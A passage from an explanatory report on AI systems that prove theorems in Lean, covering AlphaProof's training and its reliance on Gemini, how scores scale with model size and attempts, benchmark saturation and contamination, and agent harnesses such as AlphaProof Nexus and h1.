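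Gemini writes most of these variants. DeepMind prompts it with examples from a collection of 791 pairs, each made up of a Lean problem and a variant of it. A conventional program adds more by systematically changing the assumptions or the conclusion. Lean rejects anything that is not a well-formed statement. The most promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, go back to Gemini as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. Training then works as in the main run and stops for each problem once AlphaProof proves it.

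### What the extra computing bought

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalized. miniF2F contains high-school competition problems. The Olympiad set has 258 past problems, none of them in geometry. The Putnam set has 189 problems from an American undergraduate competition. The table gives the percentage that AlphaProof solved at each search budget.

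| Budget for each problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days, with retraining | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days, with retraining | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a leading open prover of 2025, had solved 5.3 per cent of the same Putnam problems. Its reported score on miniF2F was 88.9 per cent, but DeepMind used a corrected version of that set, so those scores are not strictly comparable.

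In the search-only rows, which measure the trained prover without Gemini, the 3-billion-parameter network and its search solve more than two-fifths of past Olympiad problems outside geometry once a person has written the statement. Retraining adds about 15 percentage points, partly because of Gemini's variants and partly because it uses a thousand times as much computing. At 500 TPU-days per problem, retraining for the 258 Olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run, and solved some 38 more problems than the 12-hour search.

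At the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent of those in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze the main training and settings before the 2024 contest, where AlphaProof was given the five non-geometry problems. One was a combinatorics problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. It was so awkward to state in Lean that the human translators' attempts on the first day failed.

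Four of the five problems also asked for an answer, as in "find all functions such that", which had to be proposed before it could be proved. DeepMind used the public Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the ability to run Python, to generate 500 candidate answers for each problem, which always included the right one. AlphaProof then tried to refute the wrong ones, searching for up to ten minutes per candidate. It eliminated 99 per cent of them for problem 1 and 98 per cent for problem 2, but only 7 per cent for problem 6.

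A simpler method could probably have replaced Gemini's guesses on the problems that AlphaProof solved. The answer to problem 2 is the single pair (1, 1) and the answer to problem 6 is 2, so a program that listed simple possibilities would soon reach both. The answer to the snail problem was harder to guess. According to Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, an independent analysis of the proofs, the general model o4-mini-high did not include it in a list of 300 likely answers.

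AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of retraining on each, but solved neither combinatorics problem. Only five contestants solved problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave every solution full marks. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, so the score shows which problems the systems could solve without that time limit, not how they would do under the contest's rules.

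AlphaProof's proofs do not look like ones a person would write. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion thread for Lean users, Wieser (2024) confirmed that AlphaProof searches in the formal language, not in English. Floris van Doorn pointed out there that the proof of problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12 and proves everything substantial in the base case, which leaves the other case trivial. Kim Morrison took the strange style as a sign that AlphaProof is more "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than Gemini reading human proofs. The scoring may also encourage dense code, since each tactic lowers the score by one point, however long it is.

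The mathematics in the proofs is more ordinary. Lemmata found that the proof of problem 2 rests on one good idea, working with remainders after division by ab + 1, and otherwise resembles an official solution. The proof of problem 6 works through a very long series of cases without proving anything general about the function. Tree search is well suited to this kind of work, so solving the contest's hardest problem this way may not show deep insight.

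### Gemini's share

The table lists who or what did each job, from pretraining to the Olympiad.

| Job | Done by |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | A separate network pretrained on code and mathematics |
| First Lean examples | The human authors of Mathlib |
| Training statements | Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people for about 3,500 |
| Training proofs | AlphaProof, checked by Lean |
| Variants of a hard problem | Gemini and a conventional program |
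| Candidate answers at the Olympiad | Gemini, with AlphaProof refuting many wrong ones |
| Formal statements at the Olympiad | Human experts |
| Proofs at the Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 |

Gemini's largest contribution was writing the training statements. To prepare it, experts formalized about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then generated similar reasoning for the others, which produced about 7,000 training examples. DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on these and had it formalize problems that already had a trusted Lean version. DeepMind then used a low-compute version of AlphaProof to try to prove that Gemini's statement and the trusted one were equivalent. Whenever a proof succeeded, DeepMind added Gemini's reasoning and translation to the training examples. Repeating this brought the total to about 70,000.

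So the specialised prover was also helping to train the general model. However, any two provable statements are logically equivalent, so an unfaithful translation of an easy problem would pass the test if AlphaProof could prove both versions. Using a version of the prover that uses little compute makes this less likely for hard problems.

Before the 2024 contest, DeepMind tested the formalizer on 50 Olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems, with about three Lean experts judging the results. It translated 60 per cent of the Olympiad problems and 64 per cent of the Putnam problems correctly. These figures are for one translation per problem, chosen after several filters that included a vote among candidates and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove them. Among the Olympiad problems, the formalizer got 81.3 per cent right in algebra but only 33.3 per cent in combinatorics. In a side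 experiment during the contest, it correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

The formalizer turned about 1 million problems into 80 million statements, or about 80 versions of each. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, while the main training run on those statements took 80,000. The formalizing figure covers the whole project and the training figure covers a single run, so the difference between them isn't very informative. Still, writing the statements with a general model took about as much compute as training the prover on them. Neither figure includes pretraining Gemini, which DeepMind had already done.

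### Why a wrong translation is still a good exercise

If Gemini got even carefully filtered Olympiad problems wrong two times in five, many of the 80 million statements must have been unfaithful. This did not spoil the training, because AlphaProof never receives the original English. Suppose the original problem is to show that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n, and Gemini's version has n² + 1 instead. That version is false, since n = 2 gives 5, so AlphaProof can disprove it, Lean can check the disproof, and the network learns from correct reasoning. Hubert and colleagues also note that any well-formed statement is something to prove or disprove, whether or not it is faithful to the original.

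The matchmaker also limits the computing wasted on bad statements. If Gemini gives a problem contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, so AlphaProof soon proves the statement twelve times in a row, and the matchmaker then almost never assigns it again. The matchmaker drops false statements after the first disproof. Statements that AlphaProof can neither prove nor disprove still use some computing, at a tenth of the usual weight.

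All this weakens AlphaProof's dependence on Gemini for training problems. To supply exercises, a translator only has to produce valid Lean statements that are varied, not too easy or too hard, and about the right sort of mathematics, whereas a translator working for a mathematician has to understand what the mathematician meant. Lemmata concludes that a translation error by Gemini "doesn't matter" here, since DeepMind simply needed a lot of problems.

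Faithful translation seems to have some value, since DeepMind kept refining the formalizer and paying experts to grade it. DeepMind also made many translations of each problem, partly to raise the chance that one of them was right. Competition problems are good exercises because they are designed to have solutions that are hard but within reach. A careless translation can easily lose that property and still be valid Lean.

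A weaker formalizer would probably make the most errors on the hardest problems. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) compares three open formalizers and finds that the stronger ones produce fewer unfaithful statements, and that the unfaithful share is larger for harder competitions. AlphaProof's poor results in combinatorics, where its own formalizer was least accurate, would fit this pattern. But combinatorics is also awkward to state in Lean and may be harder for a tree search, and the paper does not separate these explanations.

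### The experiment that the paper lacks

An ablation removes or weakens one part of a system to find out what it contributed. Hubert and colleagues vary the amount of main training, the search budget and the amount of retraining on a single problem. They also report that the quality and number of the variants affect how well that retraining works. They do not replace the formalizer, train the prover without its pretraining on code and mathematics, or leave out disproving. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) criticizes papers on new provers for usually omitting ablations that show where their gains came from.

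The most useful missing experiment for measuring AlphaProof's dependence on Gemini would train the same network on the same number of statements from a much weaker formalizer. Gemini would look like a convenience if the results barely changed, but if they got much worse, a large part of AlphaProof's ability would come from a general model outside the prover.

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained an open prover on statements from two formalizers. Averaged over three tests, it solved 43.3 per cent of problems when it learned from one formalizer's statements, 43.8 per cent with the other's, and 44.7 per cent with both. Phrasing alone can matter a great deal. For one problem, about when a function is even, the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on one formalizer's version and in none on the other's, although both versions were reasonable. This may explain why having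 so many versions of each problem helped DeepMind.

However, both formalizers started from the same general coding model with 32 billion parameters, and a larger general model filtered out statements it classified as unfaithful. The comparison therefore shows that two decent formalizers are nearly interchangeable, but it provides little evidence about a bad one.

A prover may also be able to write its own practice problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used three copies of a 7-billion-parameter prover: one wrote simpler problems related to those still unsolved, another tried to solve them, and a third judged whether they were relevant and clearly stated. After 200 rounds, this small prover had solved more of a fixed set of about 3,300 problems than a related 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. This suggests that AlphaProof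 did not strictly need Gemini to write its problem variants.

The judge was the important part, because without it the problem-writer learned to produce long, convoluted statements that taught the solver little. Over 80 per cent of them had conclusions joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would answer in the right format, and they used GPT-5 mini to remove faulty statements from the starting set. This is far less help than Gemini gave AlphaProof, but the makers of the prover they began with had already pretrained it and trained it on Lean.

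*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) goes furthest in removing outside problems. Its agents train only on conjectures they propose themselves, with no human problems and no formalizer to translate them. They still steadily improve at proving theorems from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, a popular introduction to Lean. But these theorems are basic facts of logic and arithmetic, far easier than Olympiad problems.

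Repeating AlphaProof's main run with a bad formalizer would take another 80,000 TPU-days, and Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups. A smaller version would need much less compute. Lin and colleagues trained both of their formalizers in under a day on eight graphics processors, and one pass of training for their prover took about 12 hours on four. Repeating their training without the filter for unfaithful statements, or with a formalizer a tenth of the size, would directly test how good the translations have to be.

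## Does a bigger base model help a prover more than a longer search?

AlphaProof used up to 500 TPU-days on a single problem. Most open provers search more simply: the prover writes a complete proof, Lean checks it, and if the proof fails, the prover starts over. Developers report the result as pass@k, the share of problems that a prover solves in at least one of k independent attempts. They can raise the score by increasing k or by starting from a stronger base model. Both take more compute, so how well a weak base model can compete depends on how many extra attempts it needs to match a stronger one.

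If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a prover has a small probability p of proving a problem on each independent attempt, it needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). That is 69 attempts when p = 0.01 and about 69,000 when p = 0.00001. If p is zero because the proof needs an idea that the prover never produces, no number of attempts will help.

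### Why scores follow the logarithm of the budget

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a prover has a 10 per cent chance of solving it within about 0.1/p attempts and a 90 per cent chance within about 2.3/p. Success on any one problem therefore goes from unlikely to likely over a fairly narrow range of budgets. With k attempts per problem, the score on a whole test is roughly the share of problems whose p is above 0.69/k.

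If a test has 60 problems, ten that a single attempt solves with probability p near 1 in 10, ten with p near 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million, then each tenfold increase in the budget solves about ten more problems. The score therefore rises with the logarithm of the budget. Real problems need not spread out this evenly, but measured curves are often close to logarithmic. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, tested a prover with 8 billion parameters on miniF2F. It solved 84.6 per cent of the problems with 32 attempts each and 90.2 per cent with 8,192, a gain of about 0.7 points per doubling. AlphaProof's search gained a little over one point per doubling on past Olympiad problems.

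A stronger base model can change this curve in two ways. If it is eight times as likely to solve every problem per attempt, it reaches any given score with an eighth of the attempts, and the curve shifts sideways without changing shape. But the advantage usually grows with the length of the proof. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the weaker model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time and the stronger one 80 per cent. The stronger model then completes the proof about once in 87 attempts, and the weaker one about once in 27,000. On a two-step proof, the weaker model can make up most of the difference with a second attempt. Real steps are not independent, but the example gives good reason to expect a stronger model's curve to be steeper on hard problems.

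Further training can also flatten the curve. Lin and colleagues found that late in training, pass@1 rose while pass@32 fell, because the prover's attempts had become more alike. Suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.001 on another. The average success rate rises from 26 to 40 per cent for one attempt but falls from 74 to 52 per cent for 32 attempts. They restored some of the variety by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the model it started from.

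### The same recipe at two sizes

Four families of open provers come in a small and a large size, with scores for both on miniF2F's 244 test problems.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, built their larger prover from DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters. They had DeepSeek-V3 plan a proof of each hard problem in English and turn the plan into a Lean outline with `sorry` at every gap. An older prover with 7 billion parameters then filled the gaps one at a time. When it filled them all, the finished proof and DeepSeek-V3's reasoning became a training example. They trained the large model on hundreds of these examples before starting reinforcement learning, in which Lean checked each attempt. They then trained the small prover on the large model's attempts from reinforcement learning.

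*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a prover trained mostly by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba. Its makers also released a smaller version that learned from the large one.

Lin and colleagues gave two newer Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, almost identical training, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of model size. Both models learned first from finished proofs, then from examples of repairing a proof after an error message, and finally through reinforcement learning. When the provers failed on a problem, Lin and colleagues extracted the unsolved goals from the failed proof as new exercises and had a general model write easier versions of the problem.

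In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B on about 800,000 Lean-checked proofs in order of difficulty, and then on proofs that each prover had written for variants of the same theorems.

| Prover | Parameters (billions) | Solved with 32 attempts (%) | Attempts the small one needs to match that large score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 and 671 | 75.6 and 82.4 | more than 8,192 |
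| Kimina-Prover Preview | 7 and 72 | 63.1 and 68.9 | about 400 (interpolated) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 and 32 | 84.6 and 88.1 | between 1,024 and 2,048 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 and 32 | 86.1 and 89.8 | 2,048 |

Pythagoras-Prover gained as much from eight times the parameters as from 64 times the attempts. If the compute per attempt grows in proportion to model size, the large prover reaches 89.8 per cent with about an eighth of the compute the small one needs. The large Goedel prover has a similar advantage, while the two Kimina provers are roughly equal in efficiency.

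The DeepSeek comparison depends on how one counts computation. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, but it also writes longer attempts, averaging 6,752 tokens on miniF2F against the small prover's 4,489. Counting only the parameters in use, the small prover needs about 30 times as much computation to reach 82.0 per cent as the large one uses in 32 attempts, and it still scores slightly lower. These estimates are rough because the computing resources needed also depend on the hardware and on how many attempts run at once.

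The gap between large and small provers also depends on the number of attempts per problem. With one attempt, the two Kimina provers are practically tied, at 52.5 and 52.9 per cent, but with 1,024 the large one is seven points ahead. A small model that learns from a large one may pick up its usual proofs and miss the unusual ones, which only matter once the easy problems are solved. Ren and colleagues write that the gap between their provers widens considerably with more attempts, but almost all of the widening happens in the first 32, where the gap grows from 3.3 points to 6.8. It then stays there up to 8,192 attempts, as it would if the larger model had only shifted the curve of success rate against attempts.

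### Where extra attempts stop helping

MiniF2F is the easiest of the standard tests. Ren and colleagues also used ProofNet (exercises from undergraduate textbooks), PutnamBench (problems from the Putnam competition), and 15 problems from AIME, an American high-school contest harder than most of miniF2F. The larger budget in the table is 1,024 attempts for ProofNet and PutnamBench and 512 for AIME.

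| Test | 7B, 32 attempts | 7B, larger budget | 671B, 32 attempts | 671B, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (% solved) | 23.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 37.1 |
| PutnamBench (of 658) | 9 | 11 | 22 | 49 |
| AIME (of 15) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The curves on ProofNet look much like those on miniF2F. On PutnamBench, with 32 times as many attempts, the small prover solved two more problems and the large one solved 27 more. At that rate, the small prover could not catch up with any realistic number of attempts. Its chance of solving most of these problems on any given attempt was effectively zero, so more search would not help.

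One result seems to contradict this. In a faster mode without written reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter prover solved 13 Putnam problems that the large one had missed. Many of the proofs relied on the same unusual facts about the sizes of finite sets, and Ren and colleagues describe this as a skill the model discovered during reinforcement learning. But when one trick solves many unrelated problems, the cause may be a weakness in the checking setup. Lin and colleagues and Leang and colleagues both leave these 13 out of their rankings, and credit DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 47 problems instead of 49.

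In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) found an even flatter curve for an 8-billion-parameter Kimina prover, which solved ten Putnam problems whether it had 64, 128 or 256 attempts at each. They then taught it to repair its own failed proofs. For each training problem, they paired a failed attempt with a successful one and had the general model Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain how to get from the first to the second. At test time, the prover either starts afresh or picks an earlier failure to repair, and a second network estimates which choice is more promising.

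| Prover | Method | 64 attempts | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina, 8B | fresh attempts only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimina, 8B | with learned repair | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | fresh attempts only | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | with learned repair | 63 | 82 | 110 |

The extra training examples alone do not explain these gains. When Li and colleagues trained the same provers on more successful proofs without repairs, the totals at 256 attempts were only 16 and 44.

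Repair helps because it changes p. After reading an error message, the prover draws its next proof from a different distribution, which may give a good chance to a proof that was nearly impossible before. By Li and colleagues' formula, repair beats starting afresh exactly when repairing a failed proof is more likely to succeed than making a new attempt. Repair therefore gains little on miniF2F, where fresh attempts already solve most problems. It also rarely worked when the tactic `linarith` could not find a contradiction. The 32-billion-parameter prover got past that error less than once in a thousand tries, perhaps because the statement it was trying to prove at that point was false.

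Leang and colleagues found the same weakness in Goedel-Prover-V2's method, which sends each failed proof back to the model with Lean's error messages. On a 1966 Putnam problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 kept a faulty plan through its corrections, while fresh attempts by Pythagoras-Prover eventually found a proof. Overall, the larger Pythagoras prover solved 88 problems with 1,024 fresh attempts, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184 attempts of up to three rounds. Leang and colleagues estimate that the two used about the same amount of computing. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure for comparing search budgets unless the attempts are of the same kind.

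Better search did not close the gap between the two provers that Li and colleagues tested. The larger one solved about four times as many problems as the smaller one, both before and after the repair training. But the provers also come from different teams with different training, so size is only part of the difference. Training matters a great deal. With 32 fresh attempts, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover solved 43 Putnam problems, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's prover, which has 21 times as many parameters.

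Results from the strongest systems do not show whether a bigger base model or a longer search helps more. In Li and colleagues' list of Putnam results, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 581 problems with a budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip, and its predecessor, Seed-Prover, solved 329. The list does not give either model's size, so the improvement could come from a bigger model, better training or a longer search.

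### Small provers with large teachers

Every small prover that matches a much larger one in these comparisons learned from proofs that a larger model wrote. The clearest example is Goedel's 8-billion-parameter prover, which beats DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter one on miniF2F. It was first trained on proofs by the two DeepSeek provers. The larger of these, running on 144 high-end Nvidia chips, also wrote many of the examples that taught Goedel's prover to correct a failed proof. The formalizer that supplied its statements was first trained on 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4.

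Goedel's 32-billion-parameter prover in turn wrote the first proofs for Pythagoras-Prover, and general models with up to 235 billion parameters rewrote failed problems as easier ones. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* introduced a prover that considers several possible answers in one call, and one version of it is built on the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras model. A prover small enough to run on one graphics card can thus be traced back, through three generations, to a very large general model that planned proofs in English.

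The 8-billion-parameter Kimina prover also comes from a larger model. According to its model page, *AI-MO/Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B* (2025), its developers distilled it from the 72-billion-parameter version, training it to imitate that model's output. It solves 77.9 per cent of miniF2F with 32 attempts, against 84.0 per cent for the larger model.

A prover may need a teacher only at the start of its training. The smaller Pythagoras prover solved 79.1 per cent of miniF2F after learning from checked proofs, and 86.1 per cent by the end of its training. Most of that gain came from about two million examples, nearly all proofs that the prover had written itself for variants of known theorems. Lean checked only a sample of these, of which 87.8 per cent were valid. Leang and colleagues also tried having the 32-billion-parameter model write this material for the small one, but the training became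 unstable. The seven-point gain is larger than the difference in score between the two models, so on this test good training data raised the score more than an eightfold increase in parameters did. Bailey and colleagues' self-play likewise started from a prover that others had already trained on Lean.

Nobody in this group has compared the same training with and without the large teacher, so its contribution remains uncertain. These small provers run without a large model, but they depended on one for their training problems and proofs. Developers can now download those proofs and use them without the models that wrote them.

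### What pretraining contributes

The most direct way to measure how much a prover depends on its base model is to train it without one. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI did this in 2020 with GPT-f, a prover for an older proof assistant called Metamath. They compared networks trained only on Metamath proofs with others first pretrained on general web text or mathematical text. Pretraining helped substantially, and mathematical text helped more than web text. Larger networks also did better, even though the Metamath library was small.

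GPT-f's networks had at most about 700 million parameters, far fewer than any of the provers above, and they attempted theorems much easier than Putnam problems. The ranking still helps distinguish the effect of a lagging model from that of a narrow one. It suggests that a prover benefits from pretraining on a lot of text, and that the text can be mostly mathematics. AlphaProof's developers similarly pretrained their network on code and mathematical text.

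Two later comparisons give mixed evidence on the value of pretraining. AlphaGeometry 2 did no better when its network was first trained on mathematical text, but geometry has a tiny vocabulary and an engine that can generate any number of exercises. Leang and colleagues trained a second 4-billion-parameter prover on the same data as their first, but made it a diffusion model, which fills in a masked proof over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It solved 63.3 per cent of miniF2F, about 23 points less than the first prover. Much of the gap came from a shorter limit on the length of training examples. The first prover's score also dropped sharply when trained under that limit, though it stayed ahead. Leang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to pretraining, because developers have trained ordinary language models far more extensively than diffusion models. This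 is plausible, but their experiment changed the type of model as well as its pretraining.

A modern version of the GPT-f experiment would use the same current recipe to train three base models of equal size: one pretrained on general text, one pretrained only on mathematics and code, and one with no pretraining. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B cannot replace this experiment, because both were pretrained on the same broad range of text.

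### What the benchmarks can still measure

MiniF2F can no longer separate good provers. Leang and colleagues ran both sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2 and of their own Pythagoras prover on its 244 test problems. All four provers solved 203 of the problems and none solved another 22, so every difference between them comes from the remaining 19. The two Pythagoras provers differ by 3.7 points at 32 attempts, which is nine problems. The benchmark also flattens the curve of problems solved against attempts. Goedel's 32-billion-parameter prover went from 91.8 per cent with 1,024 attempts to 92.2 per cent with 8,192, probably because it had little left to solve.

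Contamination is harder to measure. A prover trained on a test problem may be reproducing a memorized proof, or at least its idea. In April 2025, a member of the Lean community (2025) warned on its discussion forum that nobody had removed the miniF2F problems from Numina 1.5, a popular collection of training problems. Leang and colleagues searched their own training data for matches with the tests, from copied wording to proofs with the same structure. But such a search cannot cover Qwen3's pretraining data, which probably includes contest problems and their solutions. If a bigger base model memorizes more of them, that explains some of its advantage on miniF2F.

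To check for memorisation, Leang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite the miniF2F problems with changed variables, numbers and structure, and kept two new versions of each. Every prover they tested scored lower on the new versions. Their 32-billion-parameter prover fell from 89.8 to 85.0 per cent and their 4-billion-parameter one from 86.1 to 83.2, so the gap between them halved. Memorisation would explain the lower scores, but so would a few rewritten statements that are false, which no prover could prove. Leang and colleagues had also produced part of their training data by similar rewriting, which probably favours their provers over Goedel's.

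Open provers have more room to improve on PutnamBench. The larger Pythagoras prover solved 48 of its 672 problems with 32 attempts each and 93 with 2,048, a gain of seven or eight problems per doubling. Aleph, a closed system, has less room to improve, having solved 668 problems at a cost of up to $1,400 each. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Goedel's 32-billion-parameter prover solved 43 Putnam problems with 32 fresh attempts in Lin and colleagues' tests, but only 32 problems with 64 attempts in Li and colleagues' tests, which used a newer version of Lean.

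The most reliable comparisons are those that one team made on hard problems under one setup, and DeepSeek's is the clearest. On problems a small model is able to solve, more attempts can let it match a base model many times larger, though usually at a higher cost. On Putnam problems, more attempts barely helped, and small provers improved only when their developers made each attempt more capable, through better training data or practice in repairing errors.

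## Do general models now beat provers built for the task?

Most provers in the previous section write a whole proof and start again if Lean rejects it. General models do very badly under those conditions. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and it solved none. The 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 also solved none. But Gemini solved all 12, without any further training, when Kung and colleagues put it in a harness that returned Lean's errors and kept every lemma it proved.

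Gemini also attempted 60 Olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had formalized by hand. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 20 per cent of the easier half and 3.3 per cent of the harder half. It struggled to write long stretches of valid Lean in one go. A lack of mathematical ideas was probably not the main obstacle, because both figures stayed the same when it was given a correct English proof to translate. In the harness, where it could fix errors as they came up, it solved 83.3 per cent of the easier half and 56.7 per cent of the harder half.

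A harness can therefore give a general model some of the benefit that a specialised prover gets from training on Lean. Measuring the effect of either the model or the harness requires holding the other fixed, but many published comparisons change both.

### AlphaProof Nexus with and without AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses a general model as the main prover and gives it AlphaProof as a tool. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes a basic version and a full one. In both, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof. It reasons in English, edits the file and reads Lean's errors after each turn. If gaps remain when its session ends, it adds a comment on what it learned, and a new session continues from that file. The basic version consists of several copies of Gemini doing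 this independently.

In the full version, Gemini can send gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. One problem was about sums of numbers whose digits in base 3 or base 4 are all 0 or 1. AlphaProof proved most of the lemmas that Gemini proposed but failed on the main one. Gemini then split that lemma into three simpler ones, and AlphaProof finished the proof.

The copies of Gemini in the full version also share a database of proof sketches, which are files that compile but still have gaps. Lean can't rank unfinished sketches, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses them to choose which sketches to develop next.

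The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of these had been open for 56 years. In failed attempts, Gemini often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when prompted not to.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler agents on the nine solved problems. The basic version, without AlphaProof or the database, solved all nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. They had chosen these problems because the full version could solve them, so the test could not find problems that only the basic version solves. Kung and colleagues later solved all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro in their own harness, again without AlphaProof.

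### Epoch AI's rerun of the OEIS conjectures

The full version of Nexus also proved 44 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), out of 492 that Gemini had translated into Lean. The research group Epoch AI has since turned the 492 into a benchmark for any language model. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave each model a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining budget. The model had one attempt at each conjecture, could spend up to $50, and could either prove or disprove the conjecture.

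Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 resolved 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for Nexus. Opus 4.8 and Nexus both cost roughly $10 per solved conjecture.

The simple agent has a large lead over Nexus, but it is unclear how much of that lead comes from newer models and unchecked problem statements. Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026, two months before GPT-5.5 and three months before Opus 4.8. People had also checked that the 44 conjectures Nexus proved were correctly formalized, whereas Adamczewski did not review the statements behind Opus's 147 solutions. Some of those statements are probably misformalized, and misformalized statements tend to be easier to settle.

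In a second test, Adamczewski kept the models fixed and added subagents, a lasting memory and a to-do list to the simple agent. He used a random 100 of the conjectures, with a budget of $200 for each. Neither these additions nor an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers raised the score, but each tenfold increase in spending raised it by around ten percentage points. The newest models he tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 44 and 43 per cent of the conjectures, only a few points more than the previous generation.

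The conjectures were open, so the models could not have memorized solutions, but many of the conjectures were probably obscure. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of them, and the encyclopedia lists no references for the sequences underlying nearly half.

### One plain loop with many models

*h1*, a Meta study (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026), ran the same plain loop with many models. In its harness, also called h1, the model edits a Lean file and receives the errors and remaining goals after each edit. It can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file or reaches its turn limit, SafeVerify checks the file against the original statement. If the check fails, a language model condenses the attempt into notes, and work continues from the same file until a proof passes or the money runs out.

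The harness does not impose a plan or a division into lemmas, but its instructions tell the model never to give up, and they cite George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Some successful attempts went through more than a thousand rounds of notes or lasted up to 95 hours.

The table gives results on three benchmarks. FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. FATE-X has 100 algebra problems at that level or above. The last column covers 100 research conjectures from DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection that mathematicians have already settled in ordinary prose. A dash means Moalla and colleagues give no comparable result.

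| Model in h1 | FormalQualBench, 4-hour limit | FormalQualBench, no fixed limit | FATE-X | Formal Conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 to 8 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 13 | 83 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 14 | 90 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | – | 43 | 64 |

With newer models and the same harness, the score on FormalQualBench rose from 8 to 14, but part of that rise came from lifting the time limit. The newer models raised the score from 8 to 11 with the limit and from 9 to 14 without it. Opus 4.8 proved four more theorems than its direct predecessor, Opus 4.7. Moalla and colleagues stopped the Opus 4.8 run after 17 hours, so its score could have been higher.

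Better models also reached the same score for less money. With a limit of $25 per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 of the research conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many for less than $9 per problem. AlphaProof had solved 50, and a later DeepMind agent had solved 66 with a limit of $100. The developers of h1 got these gains from better general models released by other companies, without changing how h1 proves theorems.

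### The same model in two harnesses

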